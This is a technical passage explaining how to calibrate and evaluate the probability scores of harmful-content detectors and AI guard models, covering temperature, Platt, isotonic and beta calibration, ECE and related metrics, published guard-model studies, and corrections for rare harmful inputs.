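Guo and colleagues recommended a simpler correction, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single positive number T, the temperature. An engineer chooses T by minimising the log loss on held-out examples. For a detector with two classes and logit z,

q = sigmoid(z/T)

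Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with no intercept and a slope of 1/T, where T is the temperature. A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it. For the detector in the running example, the correct temperature at a base rate of 50 percent is 0.5.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the multiplier 1/T to test probability forecasts. A fitted multiplier above 1 meant that the forecasts "do not vary enough", and one below 1 meant that they varied too much. The running detector's multiplier is 2, so its raw sigmoid outputs vary too little by this test.

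Temperature scaling divides the score z by a positive temperature T before applying the sigmoid. This never changes which inputs reach a cutoff of 0.5, because the sigmoid is at least 0.5 exactly when the number passed to it is at least 0, and z/T is at least 0 exactly when z is.

Platt's intercept can change the decision at a 50 percent cutoff. If a is positive, sigmoid(a·z + b) is at least 0.5 exactly when z is at least −b/a, so the decision changes for inputs with logits between 0 and −b/a. With a = 1 and b = −1.5, for example, the probability for a prompt with a logit of 1 drops from 0.73 to 0.38, and the filter no longer flags it. Of these maps, only those with b = 0 and a positive slope leave every decision unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, for any number of classes, temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that always preserves the predicted class.

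Temperature scaling can change which prompts reach a cutoff other than 0.5. At a temperature of 2, a prompt that scored 0.90 falls to 0.75 and no longer reaches a cutoff of 0.8.

An engineer can apply temperature scaling even to a service that returns only probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro show that working from the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same answer as working from the logits. For two classes, a probability p becomes

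q = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Temperature scaling can't correct a 50 percent point that is in the wrong place. The mass-mean probe in the earlier example gave truthful answers an average score of 8 and deceptive ones an average of 12, and the correct logit was the score minus 10. If the two classes are equally common, the best temperature is about 27. This gives the average truthful answer a 0.57 probability of being deceptive and the average deceptive answer 0.61, so a cutoff of 0.5 still flags nearly every answer. Platt scaling can find a slope of 1 and an intercept of −10, which change those probabilities to 0.12 and 0.88.

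Temperature scaling also fails if the detector makes no mistakes on the held-out data. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches 0, and every probability moves toward 0 or 1. Mattei and Loureiro note that this would be right for a detector that never makes mistakes, but that a more realistic explanation is that the held-out set is too small. They suggest not letting T fall below 1, or smoothing the fit slightly. The limit on T is sensible for overconfident networks, but it would rule out the correct value of 0.5 for the detector in the running example. Smoothing, which Platt's targets also provide, doesn't have this problem.

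### Isotonic regression and beta calibration

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Under that constraint, it fits the function with the smallest squared error on the held-out labels, which is a step function. The usual algorithm sorts the examples by score and starts with their labels, 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until the values no longer fall.

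| Raw score | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic probability | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Only the prompts that scored 0 and 1 are out of order, so the algorithm merges them. The method fails here by giving any new prompt with a score of 2 or more a probability of 1, based on two harmful prompts. Isotonic regression can learn shapes that a sigmoid cannot, but it needs enough labelled examples to have a reasonable number in every step. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that it did better than Platt scaling mainly when data were plentiful.

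Guo and colleagues compared the methods on 19 combinations of network and data set, using the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling left a smaller gap than isotonic regression in 16 of them. But nearly all of these tasks had more than two classes, and isotonic regression had to fit a separate map for each class. The only two-class task, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, is closer to what a detector does. The gap there was 6.63 percentage points before calibration, 1.84 after temperature scaling and 1.65 after isotonic regression. Matrix scaling, which amounts to Platt scaling with two classes, also left a gap of 1.84, so there was evidently little for an intercept to correct. One data set isn't enough to show which method is best for detectors, but this result gives no reason to avoid isotonic regression.

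Beta calibration lies between the two in flexibility. It takes a score s that is already between 0 and 1 and fits three numbers:

logit of q = a·ln(s) − b·ln(1 − s) + c

If a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling applied to the logit of s. If they differ, the map can correct high and low scores by different amounts. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a score of 0.90 falls to 0.74 while a score of 0.10 barely changes, to 0.095. That would suit a guard model that is overconfident when it labels a prompt unsafe but about right when it labels one safe. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the map leaves every score unchanged, so it can preserve scores that are already calibrated, which Platt scaling applied directly to s rather than to its logit cannot do.

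Beta calibration needs slightly more labelled held-out data than Platt scaling because it has one more number to estimate. One of its logarithms is infinite when s is exactly 0 or 1, so engineers must first move such scores slightly towards the middle of the range. Amazon Bedrock's severity scores, which include both values, would need this adjustment. A negative a or b can reverse the order of some scores, so engineers usually don't allow negative values.

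Each of these maps depends only on the score. If a 1,000-token document and a short prompt have the same score but different chances of being harmful, the map gives both the same probability, somewhere between those chances. A good average log loss also doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities near any particular cutoff.

### Correcting a guard model without labels

Labelled examples of harmful prompts can be expensive to collect, and some calibration methods for language models don't need them. Contextual calibration runs the model on an input with no content, such as a blank or "N/A", and treats any preference for one answer as bias. One common version divides the probability of each answer by its probability for the empty input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With two answers, this is the same as subtracting the empty input's logit from the logit of every other input. The method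 needs one extra run of the model for each instruction template.

Aegis-Guard-Defensive had a logit of about +0.9 for "unsafe" when the input was a single space. Contextual calibration therefore lowers all its logits by 0.9, so a prompt that used to score 0.71 now scores 0.5. WildGuard's logit for the same input was about −5.3, so all its logits rise by 5.3, and a prompt that used to score 0.02 now scores 0.80.

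The WildGuard example shows the weakness of assuming that an empty input should score 50 percent. The assumption is reasonable for a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, since a blank review is neither. But a blank prompt is harmless, so WildGuard's low score was right and the correction makes it wrong. Liu and colleagues nevertheless found contextual calibration effective for classifying prompts, although temperature scaling worked better for responses. The assumption may therefore cause fewer errors on real benchmarks than this example suggests. Llama Guard 3's scores for blank responses also varied greatly with the prompt, so no single correction would fit them all.

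Batch calibration uses a batch of real, unlabelled inputs instead of an empty input. It averages the model's probability for each answer over the batch, divides each input's probabilities by these averages and rescales them to sum to 1. If the average probability of "unsafe" in a batch is 0.10, this multiplies the odds of "unsafe" for every input by 0.90/0.10, or 9. An input at 0.10 moves to 0.50, and one at 0.30 moves to 0.79.

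This helps if the model favours one answer for no good reason and the batch contains about as many harmful inputs as benign ones. If the guard was already well calibrated and only 10 percent of the batch is harmful, the method corrects the low base rate as if it were bias and makes the scores far too high. Small batches add noise because the correction then depends on which prompts happen to arrive together.

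Liu and colleagues point out that methods of this kind affect confidence only indirectly, by moving the decision boundary. These methods shift the logits but do not rescale them. If a guard model's logits are all twice as large as they should be, shifting them leaves the gaps between them twice as large too. Temperature scaling can rescale logits but not shift them.

### The ranking stays the same, but the cutoff moves

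A strictly increasing calibration map, which always gives a higher score a higher probability, leaves the ROC curve and the area under it (AUROC) unchanged. If g is such a map and c is any cutoff on the raw score s, then g(s) is at least g(c) exactly when s is at least c. The cutoff g(c) on the new scale therefore flags the same inputs as c did on the old one, with the same recall and false-positive rate. This holds for every cutoff, so the two curves are identical. The running detector has an AUROC of 0.921 with or without its factor of 2.

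Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling if the fitted slope is positive. Contextual calibration is too, if the same correction applies to every input. Batch calibration preserves the order within a batch, but prompts in different batches receive different corrections, so their order can change.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two inputs, but it can create ties. In the table of six prompts, the raw scores rank the harmful prompt above the benign one in 8 of 9 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.89. Isotonic regression turns the one misordered pair into a tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC rises to 0.94. That improvement is on the data used to fit the map. On new data, a tie can also remove a real difference between two prompts and lower the AUROC. Ties also leave an operator with fewer cutoffs to choose from. Any cutoff now flags both of the tied prompts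 or neither, so none flags exactly three of the six.

A cutoff can move far while the alarms stay the same, as happened with one detector of malicious software. In *Operational Runtime Behavior Mining for Open-Source Supply Chain Security*, Tan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on records of how Python packages behave when they run. About half of the roughly 2,570 test packages were malicious. For each version of the scores, they tried a cutoff of 0.5 and another chosen on validation data to keep the false-positive rate at or below 1 percent.

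| Calibration map | Cutoff | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 14 | 10 |
| None | 0.54 | 11 | 14 |
| Platt scaling | 0.50 | 14 | 11 |
| Platt scaling | 0.57 | 11 | 14 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.50 | 24 | 1 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.90 | 11 | 14 |

The classifier makes 11 false positives and 14 misses at a cutoff of 0.54 on the uncalibrated scale, 0.57 after Platt scaling and 0.90 after isotonic regression. The isotonic cutoff is therefore no stricter than the other two, although it is much higher.

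Tan and colleagues conclude that calibration changes the probability scale but has little effect on the trade-off between precision and recall. That holds for someone who chooses a new cutoff whenever the calibration map changes. For someone who always uses 0.5, isotonic regression cuts misses from 10 to 1 and raises false positives from 14 to 24. Total errors barely change, from 24 to 25, so whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to install a malicious package than to block a harmless one.

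The isotonic probabilities may not be accurate either. Moving the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.90 removes 13 false positives and adds 13 misses, so 26 packages had probabilities in that range and half of them were malicious. Since all 26 had a probability of at least 0.50, and some presumably had a much higher one, more than half should have been malicious. With so few packages, the shortfall could easily be chance.

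## Measuring whether the probabilities are right

A calibration map returns a number between 0 and 1 for every input, including inputs unlike those used to fit it. To check whether these numbers are correct probabilities, an engineer has to compare the numbers the map gives fresh labelled inputs with how often those inputs are harmful.

### Perfect calibration

Let q be the score that a detector gives to a randomly drawn input, and let Y be 1 if the input is harmful and 0 if it is benign. The detector is perfectly calibrated if

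P(Y = 1 | q = p) = p

for every value p that it returns. Of all inputs that score 0.8, for example, 80 percent must be harmful.

Calibration is defined for groups of inputs with the same score. Suppose half of the prompts that score 0.5 are in English and half are in Thai, and that 30 percent of the English prompts and 70 percent of the Thai prompts are harmful. The score is correct for the two languages together, but too high for English and too low for Thai.

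### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A test set rarely contains many inputs with exactly the same score, so researchers usually sort the inputs into bins of similar scores. Here is an invented example with 1,000 inputs:

| Score range | Inputs | Average score | Harmful inputs | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 400 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 200 | 0.40 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
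| 0.50 to 0.75 | 200 | 0.60 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 200 | 0.90 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and the share of inputs in it that are harmful on the vertical axis. Apart from sampling noise, a perfectly calibrated detector gives points on the diagonal. All four points in the example lie below it, so the scores are too high throughout. If a detector's scores are too close to 0 and 1, the points form a line flatter than the diagonal. When half of all inputs are harmful, the running detector's raw sigmoid scores are instead too close to 0.5, so the line is steeper than the diagonal.

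The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between score and frequency, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (inputs in bin / all inputs) × |share harmful − average score|

In the example this is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.11.

Many papers compute a different ECE under the same name. They take the detector's verdict at a cutoff of 0.5 and treat the larger of q and 1 − q as its confidence in that verdict. They then compare confidence with accuracy. An input that scores 0.40 gets the verdict "benign" with a confidence of 0.60. The same 1,000 inputs now fall into two bins:

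| Confidence range | Inputs | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 400 | 0.60 | 240 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 600 | 0.90 | 530 | 0.88 |

This ECE is only 0.01 because two errors nearly cancel. The detector overstates the probability of harm everywhere, so its confidence is too high when it predicts "harmful" and too low when it predicts "benign". If the bins mirror each other around 0.5 and none of them straddles it, ECE on confidence cannot exceed ECE on the probability of harm. An operator who sets a cutoff on the probability of harm needs ECE on that probability, because ECE on confidence can hide the error that puts the cutoff in the wrong place.

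Readers can't directly compare ECE figures across these three studies, because they calculate ECE differently. Liu and colleagues measured it on confidence, with 15 bins. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, also used 15 bins but measured it on the probability of harm, for seven models that judge images and text. *ProbGuard* (2026) compares a guard's predicted risk with a risk estimated from a language model's output distributions, so its ECE measures agreement between two estimates.

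### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average of (q − Y)², the squared difference between the score and the outcome. For a harmful input, the squared difference is 0.01 if it scores 0.9 and 0.81 if it scores 0.1. Log loss, which engineers minimise when they train detectors and fit calibration maps, also works as a test on new data. Lower values are better for both measures.

Both measures depend on calibration and on how well the scores separate the classes. In a group of inputs that all score q and of which a share p is harmful, the average squared error is

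p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² is the calibration error, which is zero when q equals p. The remainder, p(1 − p), is small when the group is nearly all harmful or nearly all benign, and largest, at 0.25, when the group is half harmful and half benign. A detector can reduce it only by sorting inputs into purer groups.

Suppose that every input in the example has exactly the average score of its bin. An engineer could replace each score with the share of harmful inputs in the bin, or ignore the detector and give every input the overall base rate of 0.31:

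| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.11 | 0.158 | 0.486 | 0.84 |
| Bin frequencies | 0 | 0.144 | 0.442 | 0.84 |
| 0.31 for every input | 0 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 0.50 |

The constant score does better than the original detector on ECE, but worse on the Brier score and log loss. Correcting the detector's calibration lowers its Brier score by only about 0.015, because most of that score comes from the mixture of harmful and benign inputs within each bin.

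Squared error and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. If a harmful prompt's score falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its squared error rises from 0.980 to almost 1, but its log loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. Log loss is therefore more informative when harm is rare and an operator cares whether a prompt's chance of harm is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. But a few extreme errors can dominate the average log loss.

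A Brier score or log loss means little without a baseline, because a constant score does well when harm is rare. If 1 percent of inputs are harmful, giving every input a score of 0.01 yields a Brier score of 0.0099. Weng and colleagues asked each of seven models to judge the same inputs under 15 wordings of the instruction, on two benchmarks. For every model on both benchmarks, the median log loss across the wordings was worse than the log loss from giving every input a score of 0.5.

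A low log loss doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the wordings with the lowest log loss on the training data had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.37, which is worse than guessing. With its wording, Gemma got 51.5 percent of its verdicts wrong, compared with 28.8 percent for a typical wording. The log loss was still lower because confident errors raise it the most, and only 57 percent of Gemma's errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 93 percent for the typical wording.

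### Calibrated scores that detect nothing

A detector that gives every input the base rate as its probability is perfectly calibrated, but it can't rank inputs, so any cutoff flags all of them or none.

Weng and colleagues included such a detector in their comparison. It gave every input a score of 0.403, the share of unsafe examples in the training data. Its ECE was 0.022 on one benchmark and 0.026 on the other. The models' scores, averaged over the 15 wordings, had higher ECEs of 0.109 and 0.163, but they ranked inputs far better, with an average AUROC of 0.73 against the constant detector's 0.5.

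When harm is rare, a useless detector can have a low ECE even if its scores don't match the base rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and every prompt scores 0, the ECE is 0.001. On the same traffic, the running detector's raw sigmoid scores would have an ECE of about 0.30, because the average benign prompt scores 0.30, even though the detector's AUROC is 0.921. A calibration map could correct these scores, but no map can separate harmful prompts from benign ones when every prompt has the same score.

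Real models show a milder version of this problem. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 0.127, but missed 54 percent of harmful items. Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 0.168 and missed 7.5 percent, though it raised false alarms on 27 percent of benign items, compared with OLMo's 10 percent.

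Temperature scaling reduced the models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 in the same study. As expected, it changed no verdict at the 50 percent cutoff, so OLMo still missed 54 percent of harmful items. Better probabilities would help only if an operator used them to choose a different cutoff or to send doubtful items to a person.

Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. These figures reflect the direction of the model's errors as well as its calibration. The model flagged 85 percent of benign items, so its accuracy on them was about 15 percent, and any confident verdicts would produce a large gap between confidence and accuracy. Separate figures can reveal an imbalance that the overall ECE hides, but an operator can't apply a different correction to each class because the true class is unknown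 when the detector is in use.

### Why ECE is hard to estimate

Sampling noise makes a detector look worse calibrated than it is. Suppose a bin contains 20 prompts, each with a score of 0.5 and a true 0.5 probability of being harmful. The share that are harmful will differ from 0.5 by about 0.09 on average. ECE takes absolute values, so gaps in different bins don't cancel, and a perfectly calibrated detector with 20 such prompts in every bin would have an ECE of about 0.09. With 2,000 prompts per bin, it would be about 0.009. Hu pooled the items from all seven benchmarks for the main ECE figures to limit this bias.

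Using fewer, wider bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors. If half the prompts in a bin score 0.42 and are harmful 58 percent of the time, while the other half score 0.58 and are harmful 42 percent of the time, the bin shows no gap because its average score is 0.50 and half its prompts are harmful. Researchers can at least check whether their conclusions depend on the bins. Weng and colleagues compared the average of 15 wordings with a single selected wording using 10, 15 and 20 bins of equal width and 15 bins with equal numbers of inputs. Averaging gave the lower ECE in 12 of 14 cases under all four binning schemes.

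No choice of bins solves the underlying problem. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, define ECE without bins, as the average gap between each exact score and the true frequency of harm at that score. If scores vary continuously, each one appears only once in a test set, with a single label of 0 or 1. Estimating a frequency from one label requires assuming that inputs with similar scores have similar frequencies of harm.

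A small change in the scores can break that assumption. Suppose 75 percent of inputs are harmful and every input scores 0.75, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the harmful inputs' scores then fall to 0.749 and the benign inputs' scores rise to 0.751. The exact ECE jumps from 0 to about 0.376 because every input at 0.749 is harmful and every input at 0.751 is benign. An ECE computed with a bin from 0.7 to 0.8 would still be almost 0. With a cutoff of 0.75, an operator would flag all the benign inputs and none of the harmful ones.

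Another proposed measure, the distance from calibration, is how far the scores are from the nearest perfectly calibrated set of scores. It can be estimated reliably, but Rossellini and colleagues give an example of this kind in which the distance is at most 0.001 even though the decisions are as bad as they could be.

They also prove that the difficulty affects any method of producing scores. A procedure that guarantees a low ECE whatever the data look like must nearly always return scores with a limited number of distinct values. Isotonic regression does this because it fits steps. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve, so it can't have such a guarantee.

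### Cutoff Calibration Error

Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure that depends on ranges of scores, since most decisions depend only on whether a score reaches a cutoff. Their Cutoff Calibration Error is

sup over intervals I of |E[(Y − q) · 1{q ∈ I}]|

The indicator 1{q ∈ I} is 1 if the score q lies in the interval I and 0 otherwise, and "sup" means the largest value that any interval reaches or approaches. On a test set, an engineer can take the inputs whose scores fall in an interval, subtract the sum of their scores from the number that are harmful, and divide by the size of the whole test set. The estimate is the largest absolute value this gives for any interval.

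In the table of 1,000 inputs, the scores in the four bins add up to 40, 80, 120 and 180 expected harmful inputs, but the actual counts are 20, 50, 90 and 150. Every bin has fewer harmful inputs than expected, so the worst interval is the full range from 0 to 1, where the total shortfall is 110. The Cutoff Calibration Error is therefore 0.11, the same as the ECE. If the first bin instead had 20 more harmful inputs than expected and the third had 30 more, the ECE would still be 0.11, but the surpluses and shortfalls in neighbouring bins would partly cancel. The worst interval would then be off by 30 inputs, and the Cutoff Calibration Error would be 0.03.

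The Cutoff Calibration Error limits how much an operator can lose by trusting the scores. Suppose the operator flags inputs that score at least τ, and each false alarm carries a loss of τ and each miss a loss of 1 − τ. With these losses, τ is the right cutoff if the scores are correct probabilities. Even if they are not, the average loss exceeds the lowest that any non-decreasing remapping of the scores could achieve by at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error.

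With τ = 0.5, the detector in the table flags the top two bins, producing 160 false alarms and 70 misses at an average cost of 0.115 per input. Only 45 percent of the third bin, the lower of the two, is harmful, so flagging the top bin alone would reduce the cost to 0.105. The operator therefore loses 0.01 by flagging both, far less than the limit of 0.22. ECE gives a stronger guarantee because it limits the loss compared with any remapping, including odd ones that flag middling scores and let high ones pass. Rossellini and colleagues argue that nobody would use such a rule, just as nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent.

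Unlike exact ECE, the new measure can be estimated from data without assumptions about the shape of the curve. With n test inputs, the estimate is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound covers the worst case, so it is too loose for most test sets. At 95 percent confidence, it allows an error of 0.71 with 1,000 inputs, and reducing that to 0.05 requires about 200,000 inputs. The estimate will usually be much closer to the true value than the bound guarantees.

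Isotonic regression has a similar guarantee. If an engineer fits it to n new labelled examples, the Cutoff Calibration Error is at most (30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ)))/√n with the same probability. At 95 percent confidence, this bound is above 1 for 1,000 examples, which is uninformative, and 0.035 for a million. The bound still proves that the error shrinks towards zero as the data grow, whatever the true curve looks like.

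Platt scaling doesn't have this property. Rossellini and colleagues describe a detector that returns 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 equally often, where no sigmoid matches the frequency of harm at each score, so even with unlimited data the best-fitting sigmoid stays miscalibrated. They offer a modified version of Platt scaling with the same kind of guarantee as isotonic regression. The counterexample matters less if the true curve is close to a sigmoid, and with only a few hundred labels, isotonic regression may still have a larger error than Platt scaling.

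Cutoff Calibration Error shares ECE's main limitation. A detector that gives every input the base rate has an error of zero on this measure too, so an engineer still needs to check how well the scores rank inputs.

### Nine guard models in 2024

The broadest study of guard models' calibration, by Liu and colleagues in 2024, tested nine guards on twelve public datasets. All nine could judge responses, and six could also judge prompts. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4 percent (WildGuard) to 28.5 percent on prompts, and from 11.4 percent (MD-Judge) to 28.0 percent on responses.

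Most of the guards were overconfident. On one set of prompts, for example, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90 percent confidence. The two Aegis guards and MD-Judge did not show the same pattern.

The averages for prompts are hard to interpret because two of the seven datasets contain only harmful prompts. On such a dataset, a guard that labels every prompt unsafe with full confidence has an ECE of zero. Llama Guard's ECE was 68.1 percent on one of the two, the HarmBench prompts, and 9.0 percent on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe. The 68.1 percent mainly reflects how many harmful prompts Llama Guard confidently labeled safe.

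Calibration was worse under jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a language model's refusals. On a set of HarmBench attacks, the guards' ECE for prompts ranged from 34.9 to 69.3 percent. WildGuard had the lowest ECE, and its F1 was 92.8 percent. Liu and colleagues warn, based on this result, that a guard can classify well and still have unreliable confidence.

However, the two WildGuard figures don't fit the general pattern of overconfidence. An F1 of 92.8 percent on harmful prompts means that at most 13.4 percent of all verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so it explains at most 13.4 of the 34.9 points. If both figures are right, most of the ECE came from verdicts that were correct more often than WildGuard's confidence implied. Such underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence, and correcting it would require a temperature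 below 1.

A guard's calibration on responses also depended on which language model had written them. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8 percent on responses from Qwen and 39.4 percent on responses from Zephyr. Each of these sets had only 33 to 69 responses, so some of the variation is noise.

A single word could change some guards' scores greatly. Llama Guard's probability of "safe" was 75.5 percent for a blank prompt but 18.2 percent when the whole prompt was the word "unsafe". Llama Guard 3's fell from 90.5 to 53.1 percent, and WildGuard's fell only from 99.5 to 92.0 percent. The word alone asks for nothing harmful, so Llama Guard's high score for harm came from an association with the word.

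Calibration methods helped only a little. This table averages the ECE percentages that Liu and colleagues report for each guard:

| | No correction | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, six guards | 21.1 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 25.7 |
| Responses, nine guards | 21.3 | 19.8 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts because it lowered the ECE of five of the six guards. But those reductions were only between 0.2 and 2.9 points, and the ECE of the sixth guard, WildGuard, rose by 9.7 points. On the two datasets with only harmful prompts, the correction brought WildGuard's ECE close to zero, but on OpenAI's moderation dataset it raised the ECE from 33.8 to 58.7 percent. One would expect both results from a correction that moves every score towards "unsafe".

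Temperature scaling may have done poorly because of the data used to fit it. Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many safe ones with alarming wording, and applied it to all the other datasets. Fitting the temperature on 100 examples from the WildGuard data worked better on that dataset. Hu's much larger improvements came from fitting the temperature on half of a pool of items and testing it on the other half. Hu tested different models, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a calibration map needs to be fitted on labeled examples from the kind of traffic it will be used on.

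### Measurements from 2026

Hu tested four guards from 2024 alongside the general-purpose models: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis. The guards' average expected calibration error was 0.13 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their documented training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. The guards also raised fewer false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

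The general-purpose models were better calibrated when they stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 than when Hu computed it from their token probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE, for example, was 0.189 with stated confidence and 0.368 with token probabilities. But the token probabilities were better at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong, so they are more useful for deciding which items a person should review. Hu could not compute an ECE from token probabilities for GPT-5.4-mini because OpenAI's service does not return them.

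Some researchers have tried to improve calibration by changing how a guard reaches its verdict. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a text and estimates how likely the hidden words would be if the text were safe and if it were unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the logit. The guard therefore has to account for the whole text instead of predicting a single verdict word, and Lek and colleagues argue that this makes it less dependent on alarming phrases. They report an ECE of 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a recent conventional guard. They were testing their own model, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

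The wording of the instruction can also matter as much as the choice of model. In the study by Weng and colleagues, the probability of harm for the same input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the 15 wordings, depending on the model and benchmark. For the wording with the median log loss, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. Using labelled examples to choose a wording and a calibration map together lowered the average ECE to 0.042 on new inputs from the same benchmark, but the same wording and map had an average ECE of 0.133 on the other benchmark.

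## How rare harmful inputs change the meaning of a score

A calibration map is correct only for the share of harmful inputs in the data used to fit it. Many safety test sets are about half harmful, but in live traffic perhaps one prompt in a hundred or one in ten thousand is harmful. When the share drops and nothing else changes, precision and the probability of harm at any given score both fall.

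### Precision from recall, false alarms and the base rate

Take N inputs, of which a share π is harmful, and a detector with recall r and false-positive rate f. The detector flags Nπr harmful inputs and N(1 − π)f benign ones. Precision is the harmful share of these alarms, and N cancels:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With its cutoff at a score of 0, the running detector has a recall of 84.1 percent and a false-positive rate of 15.9 percent. For 100,000 inputs, the expected numbers are:

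| Base rate | Harmful inputs flagged | Benign inputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42,067 | 7,933 | 84% |
| 10% | 8,413 | 14,279 | 37% |
| 1% | 841 | 15,707 | 5.1% |
| 0.1% | 84 | 15,850 | 0.5% |

The detector is the same in all four rows. At a base rate of 50 percent, about five out of six alarms are correct. At 0.1 percent, there are 188 false alarms for every correct one.

Dividing the flagged harmful inputs by the flagged benign ones gives the odds that an alarm is right:

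odds = π/(1 − π) × r/f

Here r/f is 5.3, so an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 5.3 at any base rate. If 1 percent of inputs are harmful, an alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to only about 1:19. For at least half of the alarms to be right at that base rate, r/f would have to be at least 99, so even a detector that caught every harmful input could flag no more than about 1 percent of the benign ones.

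### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

The probability attached to a single score changes in a similar way. The ratio of the two curves' heights at that score doesn't depend on the base rate, so only the prior odds, π/(1 − π), change. If the base rate changes from π to π′, then

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves this result for two classes. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a form for any number of classes and describes it as already well known. This form multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a detector calibrated on an even mix gives a prompt a 0.88 chance of being harmful, and the true base rate is 1 percent. The two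 products are 0.88 × 0.01/0.50 = 0.0176 and 0.12 × 0.99/0.50 = 0.2376, so the corrected probability is 0.0176/0.2552, or about 0.07.

Multiplying the odds by a constant factor adds a constant to the logit. Changing the base rate from 50 percent to 1 percent adds ln(1/99) − ln(1), or about −4.6. The correct logit for the detector in the running example changes from 2s to 2s − 4.6, so the slope stays at 2 and only the intercept changes.

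| Raw score s | Probability of harm, 50% base rate | Probability of harm, 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| 2.30 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.80 |

A score of 0 now means a 1 percent chance of harm. The true chance reaches 50 percent at a score of 2.30, and most harmful inputs score lower.

The 1 percent in this table is the share of harmful inputs among those that score exactly 0. The 5.1 percent in the previous table is the share among all inputs that score 0 or more, and it is larger because inputs with higher scores are more often harmful. An operator who reads the 5.1 percent precision as the risk at the cutoff overestimates that risk fivefold.

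Elkan's theorem applies to true probabilities, so the detector's outputs have to be correct at the old base rate before anyone adjusts them for a new one. The raw sigmoid outputs of the detector in the running example are incorrect because the sigmoid's slope is 1 instead of 2. Subtracting 4.6 from the raw score therefore puts the 50 percent point at 4.6 instead of 2.30, and an input that scores 1 gets a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.07. Elkan also suggests that engineers who don't know the future base rate can reasonably train on an even mix of classes and correct the probabilities later.

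### When the kinds of input change too

The correction assumes that the proportion of harmful inputs changes but the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. According to Saerens and colleagues, this means assuming that whoever assembled the training set chose examples only by class, not by content. An operator meets this condition by labeling a random sample of traffic, keeping every harmful prompt and randomly discarding most of the benign ones, but probably not by combining attacks from a jailbreak benchmark with benign trivia questions.

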